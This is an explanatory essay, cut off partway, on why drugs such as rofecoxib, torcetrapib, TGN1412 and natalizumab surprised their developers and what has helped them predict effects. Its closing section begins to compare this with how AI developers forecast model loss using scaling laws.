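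APPROVe had a placebo group, so naproxen could not explain its result. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had serious clotting events of any kind. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, longer than most of VIGOR's patients had taken the drug. The trial's safety monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. Psaty told the senators that the drug might by then have caused heart attacks or strokes in tens of thousands of people.

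### Ignorance or a discounted warning

Merck's scientists had identified both the likely harm and a mechanism for it before Vioxx was approved. In 2000, after the VIGOR results came in, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and called the problem "mechanism-based", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. Merck kept promoting the naproxen explanation. Researchers who later analysed the clinical trials found that the data had pointed to a cardiovascular risk as early as December 2000, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009).

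Heinley (2006), writing for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false" and described its marketing as balanced and accurate.

The case against Merck is weaker for the years before approval than for the years after VIGOR. In 1998, the clotting theory was plausible but unproven, and nobody could have calculated from it how many heart attacks the drug would cause. The FDA also knew of the concern and approved the drug. It was much less reasonable for Merck to dismiss the VIGOR results, which came from more than 8,000 patients and matched a prediction scientists had made in advance.

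People outside Merck could see the risk too. FitzGerald worked at a university, and the FDA's reviewer, Maria Lourdes Villalba, worked from Merck's file. Villalba later examined the records of a 73-year-old woman who had died in another rofecoxib trial after telling her son that she had chest pain, and thought a heart attack the most likely cause. The Merck scientist responsible for classifying the death had privately reached the same conclusion, but a superior preferred "unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns", Prospect reports. Merck says the concern was that people would ask why it had not identified the heart attack immediately.

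Scientists foresaw the harm without fully understanding it. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, a review published almost 20 years after VIGOR began, says researchers still do not fully know how COX-2 protects the heart and blood vessels.

### When the molecule hits something else

Pfizer designed torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. The drug targeted CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. Some people in Japan inherit a shortage of CETP and have extremely high HDL, which suggested that a drug could raise HDL in the same way (Rader, 2007, *Illuminating HDL*). Researchers had also prevented clogged arteries in rabbits by blocking CETP, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

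In early trials in healthy volunteers, torcetrapib raised HDL by up to 90% and lowered LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, by up to 42%, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. Pfizer then began ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%.

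On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later, the company stopped its trial of the drug. MDedge reported that an interim analysis had found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the other patients. In the final results, patients on torcetrapib had 25% more major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher risk of death.

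Pfizer's staff could not have noticed this sooner from the trial. It was double-blind, so neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking torcetrapib, and only an independent monitoring board compared deaths in the two groups during the trial. A smaller trial would probably have missed the problem. RADIANCE 1, which measured the thickness of artery walls, had 900 patients. At ILLUMINATE's interim death rates, a trial of that size would have had about 5 deaths on torcetrapib and 3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

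Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by an average of 5.4 mmHg in ILLUMINATE. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium. As expected, patients' blood sodium rose and their potassium fell. To find out whether CETP was involved, researchers gave the drug to rats, which lack CETP. The rats' blood pressure also rose, so torcetrapib must have been acting on something else, as *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out.

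Pfizer knew from earlier trials that the drug raised blood pressure, but discounted this warning because it expected the improvement in cholesterol to outweigh the rise. Yet blood pressure may not have been the main cause of the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators had expected the opposite. The rise may still have been harmful, since the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

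Aldosterone is a more promising explanation, because it can also inflame blood vessels and stop them working properly. Rader reports that cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in their blood salts, and thinks off-target effects probably contributed a good deal to the harm.

Neither explanation accounts for all the deaths. In the torcetrapib group, 24 patients died of cancer and 9 of infections, compared with 14 and none in the other group. Rader suggests that HDL helps fight infection and that blocking CETP might have altered HDL in a way that weakened this defence. If so, some of the deaths were on-target effects. Rader leaves the question open, and the numbers are small.

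Other companies' CETP drugs help separate torcetrapib's own effects from the effects of blocking CETP. Dalcetrapib neither raised blood pressure nor prevented cardiovascular deaths. Anacetrapib reduced cardiovascular events in a trial that followed patients for about four years, which fits the genetic evidence in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*. Blocking CETP is therefore not harmful in general, which makes it more likely that much of the damage came from something specific to torcetrapib.

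*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that an off-target effect would have had to be huge to cancel the benefits researchers expected and still leave a net harm, since lower LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and higher HDL by another 75%. This is a good reason to doubt that raising HDL prevents deaths at all, but a poor reason to doubt the off-target harm. If raising HDL does not prevent deaths, the off-target effect had no such benefit to cancel.

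Pfizer's chemists were right that their molecule would raise HDL, and for years that success made the drug look better than it was. But they may have been wrong about its other effects and about how much raising HDL would help patients.

### When the test subject differs from the patient

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped to use against rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia. It attached to CD28, a protein on the surface of the immune system's T cells. To become active, a T cell normally needs one signal from a receptor that recognises a foreign substance and a second signal through CD28. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", meaning it stimulated CD28 so strongly that the cell needed hardly any of the first signal.

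*Cancer immunotherapy trials* explains that in laboratory animals, antibodies that activate T cells also caused regulatory T cells to multiply, and these quickly restrained the other T cells. TeGenero expected the same in humans, which would make such an antibody a plausible treatment for a disease in which the immune system attacks the body.

The company first tested TGN1412 in macaque monkeys, which tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks. It used this result to choose a dose for humans:

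1. Highest dose without serious harm in monkeys: 50 mg/kg
2. Equivalent human dose, after dividing by 3.1 to allow for body size: about 16 mg/kg
3. Dose after adding a tenfold safety margin: 1.6 mg/kg
4. Starting dose, after a further reduction: 0.1 mg/kg

The starting dose was therefore 500 times lower, per kilogram, than the dose the monkeys had tolerated. The calculation followed standard practice at the time, but it relied on monkeys and humans reacting to the antibody in roughly the same way.

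On 13 March 2006, doctors at a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Two others received a placebo. Within 90 minutes the six had headaches, nausea and severe pain. They were having a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemical messengers that immune cells use to cause inflammation. All six were in intensive care within 16 hours, and at least four had multiple organ failure. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

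British regulators tested the antibody TGN1412 and found it pure and correctly made. One early theory was that CD28 differs slightly between monkeys and humans, so the antibody attached less firmly in monkeys. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work ruled this out by showing that CD28 is identical in humans and rhesus monkeys.

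The likely explanation, which researchers proposed in 2010, is that a major group of T cells keeps CD28 in humans but loses it in macaques as the cells mature. These are effector memory cells, which stay in the tissues after an infection, ready to release inflammatory messengers if it returns. In macaques, TGN1412 therefore had nothing to attach to on the cells that could do the most damage.

Laboratory mice and rats could not have revealed the problem either. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that researchers keep them in such clean conditions that they meet few infections and do not develop these memory cells. An animal test can therefore fail because of the animals' living conditions as well as their species.

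The account may still be incomplete. The antibody's stem, called the Fc region, must also attach to other cells before T cells react, and *Living in LALA land?* suggests that researchers underestimated its role.

TeGenero knew its molecule and target in detail, but not this difference between the species. Nobody else knew about it in 2006 either, so an outside expert could not have predicted the reaction from the company's complete file. An expert could have been more suspicious of the dose, because scientists already knew that antibodies of this kind could make T cells release inflammatory messengers. The monkeys had also released small amounts of these, and the review *TGN1412* says this should have prompted more caution.

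An expert group under Sir Gordon Duff investigated the trial for the British government. By a simple calculation from the dose and the antibody's binding strength, the starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg would have covered about 90% of the CD28 in a volunteer's blood, so by this measure it was close to a full dose. European regulators now advise developers of high-risk drugs to consider the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect, as well as the largest dose that animals tolerate.

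The doctors could have limited the harm even without better predictions. The first man's symptoms began within 90 minutes, so if the doctors had waited a day before treating the second, only one person would have been injured. Regulators now expect a delay between the first volunteers' doses.

TeGenero's original theory was also partly right. A Russian company later tested the same antibody in healthy volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and they showed signs of regulatory T cell activity without a cytokine storm. TeGenero had not foreseen that a cytokine storm would overwhelm this effect at the dose it chose.

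### When the harm is rare or slow

Natalizumab, which Biogen and Elan sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis. In this disease, immune cells enter the brain and spinal cord and damage the insulation around nerve fibres. These cells leave the bloodstream by gripping the vessel wall with a protein called alpha-4 integrin. In 1992 Ted Yednock and colleagues showed that antibodies against this protein could prevent a similar disease in rats. Natalizumab is an antibody based on the same idea.

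The design worked in patients. In AFFIRM, a trial of 942 people, patients on natalizumab had about 68% fewer relapses in the first year than patients on placebo. A second trial, SENTINEL, tested natalizumab together with interferon beta, an older treatment, in 1,171 people. The FDA wanted patients to have an effective medicine quickly, so it approved the drug in November 2004 on the first-year results of these two-year trials.

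In February 2005, about three months later, the companies suspended sales. Two patients in SENTINEL had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. The JC virus, which about half of adults carry without ill effects, causes PML. The disease occurs almost only in people with weakened immune systems, and doctors had mostly seen it in patients with AIDS, certain cancers or organ transplants.

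The patients' own doctors recognised the disease. News of their cases led doctors in Belgium to re-examine stored tissue from a patient who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, and had died in December 2003. They had originally diagnosed a brain tumour, but now found PML. Stored blood samples taken two months before the first symptoms also contained JC virus. A case had therefore occurred almost a year before approval, but the companies' records listed it as something else, so an outsider who read them would have made the same mistake.

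Tarek Yousry and colleagues then searched for other cases among people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They reported in 2006 that they had evaluated 3,116 people and found no cases beyond the three already known. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

A harm this rare can easily escape a large trial. AFFIRM and SENTINEL gave natalizumab to 1,216 patients between them. If each had a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be:

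(1 − 0.001)¹²¹⁶ ≈ 0.30

The trial would have a 30% chance of missing the harm even if every patient stayed long enough for it to develop. The FDA had only one year of results when it approved natalizumab, and both SENTINEL patients who developed PML had taken the drug for more than two years. The trials were large enough to prove the benefit, which many patients experienced within months, but poorly suited to finding PML.

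The infection makes sense in hindsight, because immune cells patrol the brain for viruses, and a drug that keeps them out to prevent inflammation may also let a virus spread. A designer could have worked out that brain infections were possible, but predicting which infection would occur, in how many patients and after how long would have been much harder.

### Natalizumab's return to the market

Many patients wanted natalizumab back despite the danger. In March 2006 an FDA advisory committee heard from some of them and voted unanimously for the drug's return. The FDA allowed sales to resume that June under a programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply the drug, and every patient had to enrol. Staff had to check for new symptoms before each monthly infusion, and doctors had to examine patients regularly and report any case of PML. Patients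 were also supposed to take natalizumab alone, because both SENTINEL patients with PML had been taking interferon too.

Patients continued to develop PML despite the restrictions. By the end of February 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases among 99,571 patients worldwide, or 2.1 in 1,000. This was about double the estimate from the trials, partly because patients had been taking the drug for longer. With so many cases, researchers could work out who was most at risk.

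The best clue was whether a patient had antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of past infection. Biogen had stored blood from some patients before they fell ill. Gary Bloomgren and colleagues at the company reported in 2012 that all 54 PML patients with such samples had tested positive. Two other things raised the risk, longer treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. Bloomgren and colleagues estimated the number of cases per 1,000 patients in each group:

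| JC virus antibodies | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs | First 2 years of treatment | Years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.6 | 11.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.56 | 4.6 |

For patients without antibodies, the estimated risk was 0.09 in 1,000 or less, whatever the length of treatment. The highest figure in the table is more than 100 times greater. The FDA approved a blood test for the antibodies in January 2012, and doctors have since used it to decide who should start or stop natalizumab. Some people who test negative later catch the virus, and results are occasionally wrong.

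The companies became much better at predicting PML after their drug went on sale, although its design had not changed. They learned from stored blood, treatment records and 212 people who developed it. A university laboratory with the same samples could have discovered the same pattern. Biogen's advantage was its private records. It had many of them because regulators had required doctors to track patients as a condition of letting the drug return.

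### The four gaps compared

More than one gap can apply to the same drug. Natalizumab's brain infections were rare and slow, but they probably also occurred because the drug blocks a target that normally lets immune cells into the brain. The table lists each drug under the gap that best explains why it surprised its designers.

| Gap between design and behaviour | Drug | What the design got right | What it missed | How the effect came to light |
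|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target has other jobs | Sildenafil | Blocking PDE5 relaxes blood vessels | Erections | Volunteers mentioned them in a small early study |
| The target has other jobs | Rofecoxib | Fewer stomach and gut events | More heart attacks and strokes | Scientists warned of clots before approval, and two large trials later confirmed the harm |
| The molecule hits something else | Torcetrapib | Higher HDL cholesterol | Higher aldosterone and more deaths | A monitoring board compared deaths in a trial of 15,067 patients |
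| The test subject differs from the patient | TGN1412 | Regulatory T cell activity, at very low doses | Cytokine storm | The first six people to receive it fell ill within hours |
| The harm is rare or slow | Natalizumab | Fewer relapses of multiple sclerosis | PML | Doctors recognised two cases in trial patients after approval |

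## How often drug developers are surprised, and what has helped them predict

To estimate how often drugs surprise their developers, researchers have to follow every drug approved over some period. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, did this for Canada. Health Canada approved 528 new substances from 1990 to 2009, and by October 2013 companies or the regulator had withdrawn 22 of them. Nineteen were withdrawn clearly for safety reasons, two because they had too little benefit to justify their risks, and one because of problems with the conduct of its trials.

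Regulators more often warn about a drug than withdraw it. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, safety communications and new boxed warnings, which are the FDA's strongest kind of label warning. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals. Downing told Pharmacy Times, in *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, that the risks emerged on average four years after approval. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals follow fewer than 1,000 patients for six months or less.

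*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence. Its figure is much higher, largely because it also counts ordinary additions to label warnings.

| Drugs followed | What counts as an event | Share of drugs affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 approved in the US, 1975–1999 | Withdrawal | 2.9% | Lexchin |
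| 528 approved in Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% | Lexchin |
| 289 approved in Europe, 1999–2009 | Withdrawal | 5.5% | Lexchin |
| 222 approved in the US, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal | 1.4% | Brennan |
| The same 222 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | Brennan |
| 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval in the US, 2011–2020 | Any of these, or a new ordinary warning | 69% | *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* |

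Under Downing's narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs, or 23%, would count as affected. The share also depends on how long the drugs are followed. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals and found 462 prescription medicines that at least one country had withdrawn because of adverse reactions. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18%, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of the harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal.

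These times cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they don't show how likely a new drug is to be withdrawn. They also make recent monitoring look faster than it is, because the list ends in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on it only if its harm was discovered within about eight years, while a drug launched in 1965 had almost 50. Onakpoya and colleagues think better monitoring probably explains most of the fall in the time to a first report, but some of the fall must come from this cut-off.

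### Why a withdrawal is a poor measure of surprise

A drug may be withdrawn because of a risk that was already known. Of the 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada, 11 had already received a serious safety warning. Two of them, valdecoxib and sitaxsentan, received it 20 days after approval. Use by Canadian patients could hardly have revealed a new danger in that time, and Lexchin asks whether the regulator already knew of the problem when it approved the drugs.

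Other drugs leave the market over harms they did not cause. The maker of doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Researchers later showed that it did not cause them, and it returned in 2013. The case comes from *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), which lists 166 drugs removed from the American market between 1955 and 2026. It attributes 88 removals to manufacturers, often for commercial reasons, and 78 to the FDA. The split is approximate, since the paper lists rofecoxib as banned by the FDA although Merck withdrew it.

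Countries also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Of the 462 products that Onakpoya and colleagues found, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in a single country. Bindel and Seifert point out that a regulator can easily withdraw a painkiller when patients have many alternatives, but may accept a much greater danger in a cancer drug. Rare harms are also more likely to show up in widely used drugs. The number of withdrawals therefore depends on how widely drugs are prescribed and what alternatives exist, as well as on how dangerous the drugs are.

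Many surprises never lead to a withdrawal. Natalizumab's brain infections were a serious surprise, but the drug returned to the market with restrictions. Downing's 32% is a better measure than any withdrawal rate of how often important safety information emerges after approval, but it includes warnings about risks that developers may have suspected and excludes milder surprises and welcome ones.

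Developers are wrong much more often before approval. Only about 10% of the drug programmes that enter human trials end in approval, according to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who knows this figure, inside or outside a company, can predict that most of its candidates will fail, so the company should not be surprised when one does. But it cannot tell which ones will fail.

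### The dispute over designing from a target

If choosing a target made a drug's effects predictable, target-based discovery should clearly outperform its main alternative, phenotypic discovery. In phenotypic discovery, researchers test molecules on cells, animals or people and keep those with the desired effect, whether or not they know how the molecules work.

In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony published an analysis of drugs that the FDA had approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 were first in class, meaning they worked in a way no earlier drug did. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 75 and target-based methods only 17, even though the industry had concentrated on targets during that period. Another 25 were biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins, which Swinney and Anthony counted separately. They suggested that relying too heavily on targets might be one reason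 so many drug candidates failed.

Three years later, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis reached nearly the opposite result. They extended the period to 2013 and classified 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs as target-based. They had included the biologics, on the grounds that researchers design an antibody to act on a particular protein just as they do a smaller molecule. Making the same change to Swinney and Anthony's figures more than doubles the target-based share:

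17 ÷ 75 ≈ 23%

(17 + 25) ÷ 75 = 56%

Eder's group also defined phenotypic screening more narrowly, as testing large numbers of mostly random compounds without a target in mind. Only 8 of the 113 drugs met that definition. Another 25 came from work on substances already known to be active, such as plant extracts, and Swinney and Anthony had counted drugs of this kind as phenotypic. The extra five years also mattered, because a first-in-class drug typically took 22 years to get from the first relevant publication to approval, so many drugs from the target-based era were only just reaching approval.

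Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and attributed only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs to target-based assays. This figure excludes biologics and includes drugs from long before anyone could isolate a target. Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery blogger quoted in *Types is Types* (2023), noted that Sadri counted a drug as phenotypic unless its discovery was purely target-based. Lowe added that the target-based share of new approvals had grown but, by Sadri's count, had not exceeded the phenotypic share in any year.

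The three analyses' target-based shares (23%, 69% and 9.4%) differ mostly because the analyses define the categories differently and cover different drugs. Many drugs are also discovered through a mix of methods. A team may find a molecule by testing it on a target, then choose among dozens of variants by their effects in animals. Sadri argues that this later selection builds in helpful off-target effects without anyone noticing, so even a "target-based" drug does not work through its target alone. This is plausible because small-molecule drugs bind on average to at least 6 to 11 proteins besides the intended one, according to *Novel Computational Approach to Predict Off-Target Interactions for Small Molecules*.

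These counts can't show whether starting from a target reduces surprise, because they include only drugs that succeeded, and nobody knows how many projects of each kind failed. They also leave out side effects. Eder's group found 33 drugs that had begun without a target, and the mechanisms of 9 of them are still unclear or unknown, so knowing a drug's mechanism is evidently not essential for getting it approved.

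Swinney and Anthony's figures for later drugs are more informative. Among 164 drugs that followed an earlier one of the same type, target-based methods produced 83 and phenotypic screening produced 30. The earlier drug had already shown in patients that acting on the target could help. Target-based design seems to work best once this evidence exists, though companies may also have preferred the method for other reasons.

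### What human genes reveal about a target

A company can sometimes get evidence about a target from people before it has a drug. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes the target protein more or less active, much as a drug would. If they get a disease less often than other people, this suggests that a drug with the same effect could prevent it.

The best-known success is PCSK9, a protein that raises LDL cholesterol by causing liver cells to destroy some of the receptors that remove LDL from the blood. In 2003 Marianne Abifadel and colleagues found mutations in the PCSK9 gene in French families with dangerously high cholesterol. Researchers later established that these mutations made the protein more active, which raised the question of what happens to people whose PCSK9 is less active.

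Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues answered this in 2006, using records of 3,363 Black Americans followed for about 15 years. The 85 participants with a mutation that disabled one copy of the gene had 28% lower LDL and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Only one carrier had developed the disease, so the 88% figure was very uncertain. In the same year, Cohen, Hobbs and other colleagues described a healthy woman who had inherited a faulty copy from each parent and had no detectable PCSK9 in her blood. Her good health was encouraging evidence that blocking the protein would be safe.

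Several companies then developed antibodies against PCSK9, and the FDA approved two of them, alirocumab and evolocumab, in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease, published in 2017, evolocumab cut LDL by 59%. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% on placebo, a relative reduction of about 15%. Researchers had correctly predicted from the genetic studies that blocking PCSK9 would help, but not how much. This is probably because carriers of the mutation have low LDL from birth, while the patients had already spent decades with higher levels.

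Pfizer abandoned bococizumab, its antibody against the same protein, in 2016 because many patients' immune systems attacked the drug and its effect on cholesterol faded. This kind of problem depends on the drug molecule, so genetic evidence about the target cannot reveal it.

PCSK9 is an exceptional case, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* acknowledges. To see whether genetic evidence helps more generally, Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. They counted a combination as genetically supported if other databases linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. They then compared the share of programmes that got from phase 1 to the market:

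Relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) ÷ (share of unsupported programmes that succeed) = 2.6

About 7% of the combinations that reached human trials had genetic support. If 10% of all programmes succeed, the success rates come to roughly 23% with support and 9% without it:

0.07 × 23% + 0.93 × 9% ≈ 10%

So more than three-quarters of the supported programmes would still fail. Pelacarsen, for instance, failed despite the genetic evidence behind its target.

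The advantage was greatest in phases 2 and 3, where companies find out whether a drug works. It was also larger, at 3.7, when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene. Researchers can usually be sure which gene causes such a disease, whereas surveys of the whole genome often find only a stretch of DNA near several genes. Many of the associations these surveys find have not led to drugs. Before 2020 they had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only one of these, not counting genes that also had stronger genetic evidence, was the target of an approved diabetes drug. Of the 19 genes behind inherited forms of diabetes, 4 were targets of approved drugs.

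Most of the genetic evidence in the analysis appeared after the drug programmes had started, so it shows what companies could have predicted rather than what they did. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether evidence available at one time was associated with later successes, and found that it was for single-gene diseases. This makes it less likely that hindsight alone explains the association.

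Genetic evidence can also help predict side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, compared the side effects on drug labels with traits linked to each drug's target. A side effect was twice as likely to appear on the label when variation in the target's gene was linked to a similar trait. *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets* reports a similar pattern in clinical trials, but only about 12% of the trials in its database had usable data. The method is suited to on-target effects, so studying people with unusual CETP genes would not have revealed torcetrapib's off-target effect on aldosterone.

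### Terfenadine and the search for known dangers

Companies look for off-target effects by testing new molecules on proteins through which earlier drugs caused harm. Terfenadine, a hay fever medicine sold in the United States from 1985 as Seldane, did the most to establish this practice. It was popular because, unlike older antihistamines, it did not make people drowsy.

In 1990 doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had developed torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, while taking terfenadine at the recommended dose. She was also taking ketoconazole, an antifungal medicine. The liver normally converts almost all terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the rest of the body. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine had built up in her blood. Trials in patients who took terfenadine alone would probably not have revealed this interaction.

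Researchers worked out the rest of the mechanism over the next few years. After each beat, heart cells reset by letting potassium out through channels in their surface. In 1995 geneticists found that some families with an inherited tendency to torsades had mutations in hERG, the gene for one of these channels. Terfenadine turned out to block the same channel. Fexofenadine, which relieves hay fever without significantly blocking the channel, went on sale in 1996 as a replacement. The FDA proposed withdrawing terfenadine in 1997, and its manufacturer took it off the American market in early 1998.

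Companies can now test a candidate drug on hERG channels in a laboratory dish before people take it. They measure the concentration that blocks half of the current and compare it with the concentration expected in patients' blood. In 2003 a group of safety scientists proposed a provisional margin, with the blocking concentration at least 30 times the one expected in blood. Since 2005, international guidelines have recommended testing for this effect in the laboratory, in animals and in people.

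A positive hERG test does not prove that a drug is dangerous. Verapamil, an old heart medicine, blocks hERG at concentrations close to those in patients but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks calcium channels and the two effects largely offset each other. A company that rejected every hERG blocker would lose some safe and useful drugs.

Other failures have added to the list of proteins to check. Dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug, damaged patients' heart valves and left the Canadian market in 1997. Around 2000, researchers traced such damage to a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2B. Pergolide, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that had been on sale in Canada since 1991, activates the same receptor and was withdrawn in 2007, also for valve damage. A chemist designing either drug in the 1980s had no reason to check for this, but the receptor is now on a standard list. In 2012, scientists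 from four large drug companies recommended testing every candidate on at least 44 proteins.

These panels can find only dangers that researchers have already linked to a protein. They would not have revealed natalizumab's brain infections, which probably resulted from the drug acting on its intended target. But for a harm that has happened before, a cheap laboratory test can replace a trial of thousands of patients.

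### Predicting side effects from a drug's structure

A computer can estimate whether an untested molecule will bind to a protein linked to side effects, if enough is known about which other molecules bind to it. In 2012 Eugen Lounkine and colleagues, from Novartis and the University of California, San Francisco, published a large test of this idea, covering 656 approved drugs and 73 such proteins, or 47,888 possible pairs. Their program compared each drug's chemical structure with those of molecules known to bind to each protein, and predicted that the drug would bind too if the resemblance was greater than chance would explain.

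The researchers then checked predictions against company databases that the program had not used and ran new laboratory tests. About half were correct, which is impressive because a drug picked at random would be unlikely to bind to any particular protein on the list. One correct prediction was that chlorotrianisene, a synthetic oestrogen, blocks COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. This could explain why some patients had abdominal pain. However, a drug can bind to a protein without causing harm, so the success rate for binding does not show how often the researchers could predict side effects.

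In *Pretrained transformer models for predicting the withdrawal of drugs from the market* (2023), Mazuz, Shtar and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tried to predict withdrawals directly. They used language models trained on chemical structures written as text, plus public lists of withdrawn drugs. Given one withdrawn drug and one still on sale, their best models rated the withdrawn drug as riskier about 69 to 85% of the time, depending on the database, compared with 50% for guessing.

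These models are not reliable enough to be used to decide which drugs to approve. On one database, a model identified 31% of the withdrawn drugs with almost no false alarms. On another, the same model identified 83% of them but also flagged more than half of the drugs that had not been withdrawn. Mazuz and colleagues counted a drug as withdrawn if any country had removed or rejected it for any reason, which gave them 2,018 withdrawn drugs. Their models may therefore have learned partly to recognise old or unprofitable drugs.

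Still, neither they nor Lounkine's program needed information about why a chemist had designed a molecule or what the chemist expected it to do. Geneticists at universities found the evidence on PCSK9, and any laboratory with the right equipment can test a compound on hERG. A company usually gets to run these tests first, because it has the compound and may keep its structure secret for a while. This advantage comes from access, and it shrinks once others can obtain the drug. For example, *Mapping the off-target effects of every FDA-approved drug* describes how EvE Bio is testing approved drugs, though it invented none of them. Drug developers have become better at prediction mainly by studying people's genes and keeping track of past failures, and outsiders can learn from both.

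## What AI developers can predict before release

Like drug companies, AI developers can learn from earlier products. Before training a large model, they usually train many small ones, which cost far less, and look for trends that should continue at the larger size. The best-established trends concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word on average.

### Predicting the average error

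Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add parameters and training text. Researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. In simplified notation, the most widely used one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, adopt, is:

Loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents by training small models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

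Suppose both exponents are 0.3. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with ten times as much can make both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger. Each of the last two terms then shrinks to about 71% of its previous value:

3.2⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.71

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula that depends only on computing power, *C*:

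Loss = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

OpenAI fitted a formula relating loss to computing power, using results from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the formula to predict, very accurately, the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code that was not in the training data. Outsiders also knew the general formula, but they had no results from OpenAI's small models, and the company did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computing power its training used.

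Other forecasts have been less accurate. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training data, while "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the first paper trained their models on too little text for their size.

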